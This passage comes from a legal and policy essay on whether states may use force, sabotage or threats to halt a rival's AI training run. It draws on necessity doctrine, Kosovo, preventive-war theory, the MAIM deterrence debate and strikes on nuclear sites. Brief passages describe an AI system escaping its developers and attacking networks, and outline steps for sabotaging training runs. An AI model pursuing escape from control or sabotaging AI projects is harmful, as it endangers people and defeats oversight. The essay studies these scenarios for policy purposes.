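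A coalition led by the United States would face a similar objection. R could say that American companies had designed its chips, invented many of its methods and started the race it was trying to join. Under the Commission's commentary, a contribution must be substantial to defeat the plea, so selling R a few chips years earlier might not be enough, but years of encouraging the same technology might be. Countries without large AI companies would have a stronger plea but usually less power to stop R.

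### What necessity could excuse

Governments have used necessity, or something like it, to justify breaking rules less fundamental than the ban on force. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas, where it had no authority over foreign ships, because it feared hunters would wipe out the seals before states could agree on limits. It called the ban precautionary and offered Britain talks on a permanent solution. The coalition could likewise present a brief interruption of R's training as a temporary measure to leave time for an agreement.

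Suppose a coalition member supplies R's electricity under a treaty and can cut power to the data centre without affecting the rest of the country, or the coalition can pause the training run through a cyber operation that damages nothing. Either act might violate R's rights, but R could resume the run later. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the plea of necessity as a defence for breaking an obligation to a "less imperilled" state. If the danger is real, a state that loses some weeks of computing is clearly less imperilled than countries that might lose their whole populations.

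The same conditions give a very different result for an airstrike:

| Condition | Pausing R's training | Bombing the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Met | Met |
| Grave and imminent peril | Doubtful without evidence about R's model | Equally doubtful |
| No other way | Possible once training has begun | Not met if a pause would work |
| No serious harm to an essential interest of R or the world | Probably met if other services keep running | Doubtful, especially if R might retaliate with nuclear weapons |
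| No substantial contribution by the coalition | Depends on its members | Depends on its members |
| The law allows the plea for this kind of act | Probably | No |

The last condition rules out the strike even if the coalition meets all the others. According to *State responsibility*, Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and the use of force is the main example. The UN Charter sets out when states may use force, so a state cannot plead necessity to add another exception. The Commission treats the *Caroline* affair of 1837 as a case of necessity, but notes that the law on force was quite different then.

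Article 26 leads to the same conclusion, because aggression violates a peremptory norm. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory. The coalition could still argue that a small, precise strike is not aggression, since the Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the ban on aggression but not a ban on every use of force. The 1974 definition also lets the Security Council decide that an incident was too minor to count, but destroying a national data centre would hardly be minor. Belgium invoked necessity for its 1960 military intervention in the Congo, and the Security Council debated the intervention without addressing that plea.

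Even if its plea succeeded, the coalition would have to respect R's rights again as soon as the emergency ended, and it might owe R compensation for the lost computing time. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its own plea succeeded. A pause would leave R's chips and partly trained model intact, so the coalition would need to use the time to get an agreement or a Security Council decision.

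### The *Torrey Canyon*

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Oil spread towards the English coast. After other attempts to limit the damage failed, the British government sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil.

Britain gave no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had resorted to bombing only after everything else had failed. No government protested. In 1969 states adopted a convention that lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after an accident. The state must normally consult the ship's home country first, keep its measures proportionate and pay for any damage it causes by going further than necessary.

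The case appeals to those who want to act on AI before the law provides for it, because Britain took action that the law did not clearly allow and other countries then wrote a treaty allowing it. *State responsibility* lists the case among the precedents for necessity.

But the *Torrey Canyon* was an easy case in almost every respect. The crew had left, so the bombs threatened nobody on board. The wreck lay outside every country's territory, and Liberia had little reason to defend it. People could see the oil, and nobody doubted that more of it would reach the shore. By contrast, R's data centre is in R's territory, has people working in it and belongs to a project that R values. The harm the coalition fears has not begun, and R disputes that it ever will.

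A closer parallel would be an AI system that had escaped its developers and was attacking other networks from computers abroad, with nobody controlling it. If the host country could not respond in time, a foreign government might delete the system without permission. The host would lose nothing it wanted, and the damage would already be visible. Other governments might well stay silent, as they did in 1967, and then agree on rules for the next emergency. Such a precedent would do little to justify an attack on a laboratory whose government was still in charge and objected.

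### Kosovo

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 is a much better-known precedent for breaking the law on the use of force in a good cause. Yugoslav and Serbian forces were attacking the ethnic Albanian majority in Kosovo, then a Serbian province, in a campaign against separatist rebels. In 1998 the Security Council had called the situation a threat to peace and security in the region but had not authorised force, which Russia and China opposed. After Yugoslavia rejected a settlement in peace talks in France, NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days, until Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo.

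NATO's leaders said that diplomacy had failed and that they had to intervene in Kosovo to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. Most avoided claiming a general right to intervene. Belgium went furthest. When Yugoslavia sued it at the International Court of Justice, Belgium argued that the intervention was lawful and, if not, that necessity excused it. The Court later dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on either argument.

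*The Kosovo Report* (2000), by the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which the Swedish government had initiated, concluded that NATO's intervention was "illegal but legitimate". The commission considered it illegal under the UN Charter because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomats had exhausted their options and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression. The commission also admitted that NATO had failed to prevent mass expulsions during the bombing, when Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo.

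Calling an act unlawful but legitimate has an advantage over claiming a new legal exception, because a government that admits it broke the rule leaves the rule in place for everyone else and has to defend its action on the particular facts. But NATO governments mostly avoided such a clear admission, and many other states rejected the idea altogether. When Russia proposed a Security Council resolution demanding an end to the bombing, only China and Namibia voted with it, and twelve members voted against. That vote did not mean that most governments accepted a right to act without the Council. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention".

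At the UN's World Summit in 2005, governments accepted that every state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly failed to do so and peaceful means were inadequate, the others were prepared to take collective action "through the Security Council". Governments had adopted much of the moral argument for intervention, but the text gave no government or alliance a right to use force when the Council was blocked, which is the exception NATO would have needed in Kosovo six years earlier.

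The coalition could not use even this text against R, because the four crimes do not include reckless AI development and R is not attacking its own people. Adding reckless AI development as a fifth crime would still leave the decision with the Security Council.

### Does the moral case for Kosovo extend to AI?

*The "Bush doctrine"*, a law journal article that defends some preventive wars, argues that the case for them closely resembles the case for humanitarian intervention. Both cases rest on the claims that force can sometimes prevent much greater harm and that the UN Charter forbids it even then. The main difference is that preventive war protects the attacker's own people rather than the people of the target country.

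A strike on R would fit each category only in part. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, the strike would protect R's citizens as well as the coalition's, so it would resemble the Kosovo intervention more than an ordinary preventive war. But many Kosovo Albanians wanted NATO's help against forces that were already killing them. R's citizens may support their government's project and disbelieve the forecast used to justify the strike, and some of them would die in it.

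The coalition would also have to rely on estimates of computing power and the opinions of divided experts, whereas refugees, journalists and monitors could describe what was happening in Kosovo before NATO acted. The coalition might still be right. Later generations sometimes approve of governments that overrode other states' legal rights, as with Britain's campaign against the slave trade, but the coalition would have to act without knowing whether they would approve.

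### Making preventive force accountable

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2004) is one of the most detailed proposals for permitting force before an attack is imminent. It starts from the basic human rights of all people, whatever their nationality. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if force is sometimes justified to stop massive violations of those rights that have already begun, it may sometimes be justified to prevent such violations.

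They also recognise that waiting can be dangerous. Britain and France had better evidence in 1939 than in 1936 that Germany threatened them, but by then Germany was harder to stop. The trade-off could be worse for AI, because a finished model is easy to copy.

Buchanan and Keohane do not trust governments to make this judgement alone. Under their scheme, a state that wanted to use preventive force would work through these steps:

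1. It would enter into a contract with a diverse group of states that set the conditions for acting.
2. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial review.
3. If the Council authorised the action, the reviewers would later check whether the state's claims had been accurate and its force proportionate.
4. A state that had acted without good grounds would face penalties. If the review showed that the action had been justified, the states that had opposed it could be penalised instead.

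If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Powerful states could deposit money beforehand to make sure they paid any compensation, as in the 1981 agreements that ended the Iranian hostage crisis. The Council could agree to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that an intervening state with a permanent seat could not veto the findings.

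The invasion of Iraq influenced the proposal. Buchanan and Keohane noted that nine months after it began, the United States had not shown that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction or that there had been good reason to think so. Their scheme would penalize a government for such a mistake, giving it a reason to check its evidence before acting.

MIRI's draft agreement is weaker on this point because only the agreement's members review a strike. A coalition that wanted outsiders to see a strike as legitimate could adopt the contract, the deposit and the impartial reviewers.

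Critics have questioned who should decide and whom a state may attack. Kaufman (2005), in *What's Wrong With Preventive War?*, thinks preventive force can be justified, but only with the Security Council's authority, unless the Council has failed altogether. One veto in R's favour would not show that the Council had failed altogether. Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive war a useful tool*, is more willing to let states act without the Council, for instance to stop weapons proliferation or the spread of a deadly disease, but he thinks a government that cannot persuade other democracies should hesitate. By the time of *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane had themselves become sceptical of letting a coalition of democracies authorise force, and they turned to arrangements in which a state agrees in advance to intervention on its own territory. The coalition's members could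 make such agreements with one another, but R would not make one.

Steven Lee, in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), objects that good procedures do not explain why the target has lost its right not to be attacked. In ordinary self-defence, an attacker loses that right by attacking, but the target of a preventive war has not yet attacked. Buchanan and Keohane can answer by analogy with criminal law, which punishes people for conspiring to commit a crime before they carry it out. The analogy works for a government plotting an attack but works badly for R, which may have no plan to hurt anyone. The coalition would have to argue that recklessness is enough, as it sometimes is when the police stop a dangerous driver before he hits someone. Even then, the driver broke a law that applied to him, but R has not accepted the cap.

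### Why a general licence would cause more wars

David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), judges rules about war by what would happen if states generally followed them. He thinks the ban on first strikes is justified mainly because it prevents wars, and less because it protects sovereignty. He argues that a general right of preventive war would make wars too frequent and too routine.

If state A may attack its rival B because B could become dangerous, then B has good reason to fear A and may attack first on the same grounds. Each side's preparations give the other a justification. Governments also tend to overestimate threats from their enemies, so a rule that depends on their forecasts would permit many unnecessary wars.

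AI development could set off this cycle in several countries at once. Every state with a large AI laboratory would have a reason to hide it, protect it with missiles or finish its work before anyone attacked. The rule might therefore increase the haste and secrecy that the coalition fears.

The coalition can reply that it wants a narrower rule. It would strike only if R exceeded a published limit that the coalition's members also obey, and only after R had refused inspection. A fixed limit leaves less room for fear and self-interest to influence the decision than a vague idea of danger does. But R did not help to set the limit, and the coalition has no special authority to set one. A rival group could publish a different limit, perhaps one that banned the coalition's own military AI, and claim the same right.

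Luban does accept a narrower doctrine, which allows preventive war against a serious threat from a rogue state. Besides building weapons, such a state has a militaristic ideology and a record of violence, which make a future attack probable enough to treat the war as an early form of self-defence. He excludes threats to economic interests, so the coalition could not attack R merely to keep its lead in AI. He also excludes threats whose seriousness does not depend on the target's deliberate actions, because including them would justify too many wars.

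That second exclusion is a serious obstacle if the coalition fears an accident, because R has chosen to train the model but not to cause a catastrophe. The coalition could argue that a government which continues after clear warnings is deliberately exposing others to the risk. That argument would bring R closer to Luban's limited doctrine, but R would still lack the ideology and violent record he requires. R might qualify if it had a long history of attacking its neighbours and its officials had discussed using the model against them.

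### Reviewing a strike on R

A review after the event would be harder for AI than it was for Iraq. Inspectors could search Iraq for weapons and report that they had found none. If the coalition destroyed R's data centre before the model was finished, reviewers might never learn whether the model would have been dangerous. And if states wrongly blocked action and the result was human extinction, nobody would be left to impose penalties on them.

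Reviewers could still check the claims behind the coalition's forecast. They could ask whether R had exceeded the cap, what safeguards it had used, whether its engineers had reported warning signs and whether the coalition had ignored a reasonable offer. The coalition could name those claims before acting and deposit money in case they were false. Confirming them all would show that the coalition had not lied or been careless with the evidence, but not that the strike had prevented a disaster. The families of the people it killed could reasonably say that whether it had prevented one was the question that mattered.

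## The view that threatened sabotage will decide the matter

A government that expects a rival's AI to overpower it may not wait for legal advice or an impartial review. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that no great power will let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because the winner could dominate everyone else or lose control of what it had built. They therefore expect each power to threaten to disable the others' projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

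### From espionage to open attack

The pressure on a rival project would rise in steps:

1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training run, for instance by tampering with the data.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or aircraft destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, at the risk of a general war.

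Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks and think strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary. A state that expects sabotage may prefer to negotiate, and each step gives it another chance to back down.

To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states explain in advance which projects they would attack and how. States would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and let rivals verify what the computers were doing. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival saw the protection as a bid for dominance.

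This view fits version two of the case of State R, in which R is a nuclear power with its own AI laboratories, much better than version one, in which R is small. A nuclear-armed R can threaten the coalition's data centres just as the coalition threatens R's. A small R cannot, so the threat is not mutual and the coalition is enforcing its rule by force.

R's training run might not provoke an attack under MAIM anyway. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes as the main trigger an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. R could run its chips for a month and exceed MIRI's cap 130 times over without starting such a recursion.

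### The trouble with red lines

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet, and doubts that MAIM meets most of them.

| Condition | MIRI's doubt |
|---|---|
| The target cannot get what it wants without crossing the red line | Each new model helps a little more with AI research, so a state can edge forward |
| The threatening state can tell when the target crosses the line | Even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do |
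| It can communicate the line clearly | *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define a "destabilizing" project precisely |
| It is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | An open attack could lead to a wider war |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
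| The target weighs costs and benefits | Fear could make its leaders either cautious or reckless |

MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. States are supposed to gain access to rival laboratories by threatening sabotage, but without that access they may not know when to carry out the threat. They could threaten something else their rivals value, but that would bring them closer to ordinary war.

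Wildeford and Delaney contrast threatened sabotage with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming and knows who fired, but AI progress has no comparable moment.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent does not need an exact line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Governments could clarify their AI red lines through regular talks, and if talks failed, a first act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

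The comparison with infrastructure is only partly convincing. Nobody knows exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response, but everyone would notice if the power grid went down. Companies are handing AI research over to AI gradually, so governments could argue for a long time about whether people were still in charge of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress have arguably begun, because coding agents already do so much of the engineering.

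MIRI would rather draw the line at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. R would then cross the line when it installed its chips. But the earlier the coalition draws the line, the weaker its legal case for force becomes. The coalition could be sure that R had 100,000 chips, but owning chips is even further from an armed attack than training a model is.

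### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Even a state that sees the line crossed may be unable to stop the project. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a developer whose training run is spoiled can resume from an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never halted development.

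Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state that defies the threat risks losing only the AI programme it would lose by giving in, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. They also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences if it expected rivals to keep escalating.

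Whether threatened sabotage will decide the matter depends on whether rivals would escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that sabotaging an American data centre was more dangerous than letting the United States win. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American warning to show that vague threats can deter. If they are right, such warnings may also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

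A threat can work even if neither side wants to carry it out. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls how the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither would deliberately start a fire that killed them both, but each can frighten the other by making an accident more likely. Minor sabotage between nuclear powers could work the same way, deterring a rival only by creating a real risk of a war that nobody had chosen.

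No government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, has urged policymakers to implement the strategy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, instead calls for the United States to deter attacks on its own AI assets by signalling red lines while keeping its possible responses secret. If that succeeded, other states would find it harder to threaten American projects, and the vulnerability would no longer be mutual.

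### Why the threat itself may be illegal

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance. They consider the threat proportionate and expect international norms to become more tolerant of it as governments recognise the danger.

But the Charter also bans threats to use force where using it would be unlawful, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers can say that they threaten force only in response to an attack, and the Court declined to rule on their policy of deterrence as a whole. States that adopt MAIM cannot say the same, because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, as Hendrycks and Khoja themselves stress. A threat to bomb R's data centre unless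 R stops training would therefore be lawful only if the training amounted to an imminent armed attack, which the coalition probably could not show.

A threat to corrupt R's training data without damaging anything would probably fall outside Article 2(4), although R could still call it unlawful intervention. The legality of a threat also depends on how explicit it is. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court did not treat American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders as an unlawful threat. But in 2007 an arbitral tribunal ruled against Suriname, whose navy had ordered an oil rig licensed by Guyana to leave disputed waters or face the consequences. A state therefore takes less legal risk by hinting at force than by issuing an ultimatum, but MAIM works best when rivals know which projects would provoke an attack.

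An unlawful threat could also invalidate any agreement it produced. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will push reluctant states into accepting verification. But a treaty is void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. If R admitted inspectors to avoid an airstrike, its next government could expel them and say R had never been bound. Consent that the coalition won by withholding chips would be more secure, because the states that negotiated the convention chose not to extend Article 52 to economic pressure.

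### Allies, retaliation and how others read the act

A government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore all of this. It would still need other countries' help, and legal justification affects who gives it. More than thirty states joined the campaign against Iraq in 1991, which the Security Council had authorised. In March 2003, when states disagreed over whether the Council had authorised an invasion, Turkey's parliament failed to approve a plan for American troops to invade Iraq from Turkish territory. Turkey's constitution lets parliament admit foreign troops only in cases that are legitimate under international law. Public opposition to the war also influenced the vote, but a coalition that needed bases or airspace near R could meet the same obstacle.

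The law also affects who may join the fighting afterwards. If the coalition's strike gave R a right of self-defence, any mutual defence treaty R had would probably apply. As long as R's response was necessary and proportionate, the coalition's members could not call it an armed attack on them, so their own allies would have no treaty duty to defend them.

A published justification can also reassure countries that are not the target. If the coalition explained that R had exceeded a known limit and refused inspection, other governments could see how to avoid the same treatment. Without an explanation, they would have to guess whether the coalition feared an accident or wanted to protect its own lead in AI.

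Secret sabotage makes this harder. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can trace the attack. But if R can't trace the attack, it might retaliate against the wrong country. Secrecy would also slow the change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, because new custom depends on states making their claims openly. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, for now, governments see AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable.

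### Would informed states need enforcement?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that a race to superintelligence could provoke attacks, but they conclude, more hopefully, that each state should prefer that nobody builds it. They argue that a state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. That same advantage would give rivals a reason to attack the project. It could also allow a system that escaped control to overpower the state that built it, or a small group in control of the system to overthrow its own government.

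They call this a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if its rival does, but would rather race if its rival is racing. Their example gives a state these payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should hold back whenever *p* is greater than 1/9. With these payoffs, verification could keep both sides from racing even if it were far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman think that once political leaders understood the danger, the prospect of conflict might be "enforcement enough".

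The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a state that races alone. If that state expected 12 instead, racing would be its better choice whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, describes a situation closer to this second case. He argues that any treaty will be vulnerable because a state that broke it and built a reasonably well-behaved superintelligence could gain so much. He proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gain.

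Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races to build a superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will go ahead. Reliable inspections could change its decision by lowering its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10 per cent.

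Their argument helps least with a government that does not believe in the danger. If R refuses inspectors because it distrusts the coalition or wants to protect military secrets, better verification might persuade it to accept them. But if R thinks that superintelligence is safe, or that its own project will never produce one, it will not see its payoffs as the table presents them. The coalition would then have to persuade R of the danger or find some way to stop it. Even among informed states, Katzke and Futerman rely on fear of conflict to secure compliance, so their approach still involves some threat.

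The five views disagree on several questions that legal texts alone cannot settle. The case for wider self-defence depends on whether past strikes on other states' weapons programmes have changed the law, which defenders of the strict view deny. Anyone who relies on embargoes, sabotage or bombing has to show that a few states can enforce a limit on an unwilling one without making the danger worse. The coalition's evidence depends on what R's refusal to admit inspectors proves, since R has a right to refuse and may have innocent reasons. All five views also draw on rules or examples from weapons, pollution and war, which are useful only if AI resembles those cases in the ways that matter.

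## Have attacks on nuclear sites changed the law?

The coalition would have a much easier case against R if customary law already let states destroy a dangerous weapons programme before it produced a weapon. Governments have used force against other countries' nuclear projects several times since 1945, and some lawyers think these attacks are changing the law. But the attacks help the coalition's case only if the attackers claimed a legal right to use force and most other governments accepted the claim. The results matter too, because force that makes a programme larger or harder to monitor is difficult to defend as necessary.

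### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The US government considered bombing the sites, launching a wider air campaign and invading. President Kennedy instead ordered the navy to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. The name did not change its legal character. Karimi, who teaches international law at Shahid Beheshti University in Iran, notes that several lawyers regarded it as a real blockade. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockades of another state's ports.

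Kennedy's lawyers looked to the Organization of American States (OAS) for authority. Its members unanimously supported a resolution recommending that they take whatever measures they thought necessary, "including the use of armed force", to stop further deliveries and keep the missiles from becoming an active threat. The members relied on the Rio Treaty of 1947, a regional defence pact that covers dangers to peace as well as armed attacks. But Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, which the OAS did not have. American lawyers replied that the OAS had only recommended the quarantine and that the Council had not objected, though the United States could have vetoed any objection.

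During the Cuban missile crisis, some government lawyers would have justified force as self-defence. Kennedy said he was defending American security but carefully avoided Article 51, as Anthony D'Amato observed in *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (1983). Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later explained that he did not want to stretch the words "armed attack" to cover a threatening deployment of weapons, because each government would then decide for itself when to use force. The Soviet Union could also have made the same argument about the American nuclear missiles in Turkey.

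On 28 October the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Cuba refused to admit UN inspectors, so the Americans checked the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships. The coalition might learn from the bargain, but it cannot cite the quarantine as a precedent for bombing R, because the United States deliberately did not claim the right that the coalition would need.

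### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons, could have a bomb by 1985 and meant to use it against Israel. It claimed self-defence under Article 51, and its representative argued that governments had to interpret "armed attack" in light of the speed and power of nuclear weapons. Israel was openly asking for a wider right of self-defence, and the coalition would make nearly the same argument about superintelligence.

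In resolution 487, the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. The United States voted for the resolution and said that Israel should have used diplomacy. Karimi infers that the United States did not think its own quarantine had established a right to remove nuclear threats by force. On paper, Iraq had a good record. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it regularly let inspectors visit its installations. Israel had refused such inspections at its own nuclear facilities.

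Many people have since treated the raid as a success. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and it had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this account in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq turned from reactors to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder. The programme was badly run, but within ten years it had brought Iraq close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

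The two accounts are partly compatible. Israel may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by closing off one route to it, while giving Saddam Hussein a stronger reason to want one and to hide the work. Nobody can know what he would have done with the reactor. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors were watching and led Iraq to set up laboratories they did not know about, which makes Israel's claim of necessity weaker than it looked in 1981.

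### Al-Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American officials identified it as a nearly complete reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Israel gave no legal justification at the time of the strike and did not admit to it until 2018. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and was reluctant to discuss the site. It later called the strike aggression, but few other governments protested. The strike seems to have worked, since Syria cleared the site and nobody has shown that it built another reactor.

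Karimi argues that the mild reaction does not suggest that governments accepted such strikes by 2007. The International Court of Justice has said that silence "may also speak", but only when another state's conduct calls for a response. In 2018 the International Law Commission added that the silent state must have been in a position to react. Karimi thinks other governments were not in that position, because Syria itself said nothing about the attack for some weeks.

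That explanation covers only the first weeks. Even then, the UN had a Syrian letter dated 9 September, three days after the strike, which Karimi cites. By the spring of 2008 any government could read the American account of the reactor, and most still said nothing. A better reason to discount the silence is that Israel had not claimed a right to strike, so other governments had nothing to accept or reject. They may have been relieved that the reactor was gone without believing that states have a right to bomb each other's reactors. Karimi also points out that states cannot normally change a peremptory norm, such as the ban on force, by failing to object.

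### Iran, June 2025

Iran's programme was much more advanced than Syria's or Iraq's had been. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and weapons need about 90. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had never reported that it had turned the programme to military use. But on 12 June the agency's board accused Iran of breaking its nuclear commitments. Israel began attacking nuclear sites, military bases and senior personnel the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

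Israel told the Security Council that it had acted as a "last resort". According to Karimi, its letter described Iran's nuclear and missile programmes as a threat thirteen times and as an existential threat three times. The United States claimed to be defending Israel. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, the US Mission to the United Nations added that the strike had advanced American interests in "eliminating Iran's nuclear programme". Advancing such an interest is not a ground for using force under the Charter.

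The Council met three times without reaching agreement. Russia, China, Algeria, Pakistan and Guyana were among the states that considered the attacks unlawful. Karimi puts Britain, France, Denmark, Greece, Panama and Somalia on the other side, because each either invoked Israel's right of self-defence or stressed the danger from Iran's programme.

His count may be too high, because only a statement about self-defence addresses the law. After the American strikes, Britain told the Council that the United States had acted to alleviate a threat and that British forces had taken no part. Rebecca Hamilton points out in *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (Just Security, 2026) that Britain carefully avoided calling the strikes unlawful. It did not call them lawful either. Governments don't help to make a new rule by welcoming the result of an attack without defending its legality.

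Scholars disagreed as well. According to Just Security, Marko Milanovic argued within hours that Israel's attack was almost certainly illegal, because international law gives no right to attack a weapons programme on the grounds that an enemy might use the weapons later. A group of scholars in Völkerrechtsblog also found no basis for preventive self-defence in the UN Charter or customary law. Nicholas Tsagourias disagreed, arguing that a country facing a nuclear attack can defend itself only before it happens.

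### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran on a much larger scale. They carried out almost nine hundred strikes in twelve hours and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior military command, according to Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026). Iran fired missiles and drones at American targets and neighbouring countries and disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. At the time of the attack, the United States and Iran had just finished a third round of indirect talks and were preparing for more in Vienna, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*.

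American officials gave several justifications in the first few days. Trump said Iran had been about to attack first. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, suggested Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, but later backed away from this. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, treated 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who compare these statements in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), note that the White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

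By 10 March the government had a more consistent argument. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, Waltz called the operation the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, developed the idea in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He listed Iranian attacks going back to the 1983 bombing that killed 241 American service members in Lebanon, as well as the missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024. He argued that the June 2025 ceasefire had only paused the war, and that a state already at war does not have to show that each new operation answers an imminent attack. The United States therefore did not "rely on a theory of imminence".

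In a footnote, Rubinstein made the argument the coalition would need. He wrote that a state need not wait until an openly hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to act might come before that government obtained the weapon. But he offered this as background to a war he justified on other grounds. The State Department posted the memorandum on its website but did not send it to the media or promote it on social media, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades*.

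Israel took a similar position. Meletis (2026) reported that Israel invoked self-defence in its letter of 10 March and described Iran's policies as a threat to Israel's existence. Israel also said it had killed Khamenei in the context of an ongoing armed conflict.

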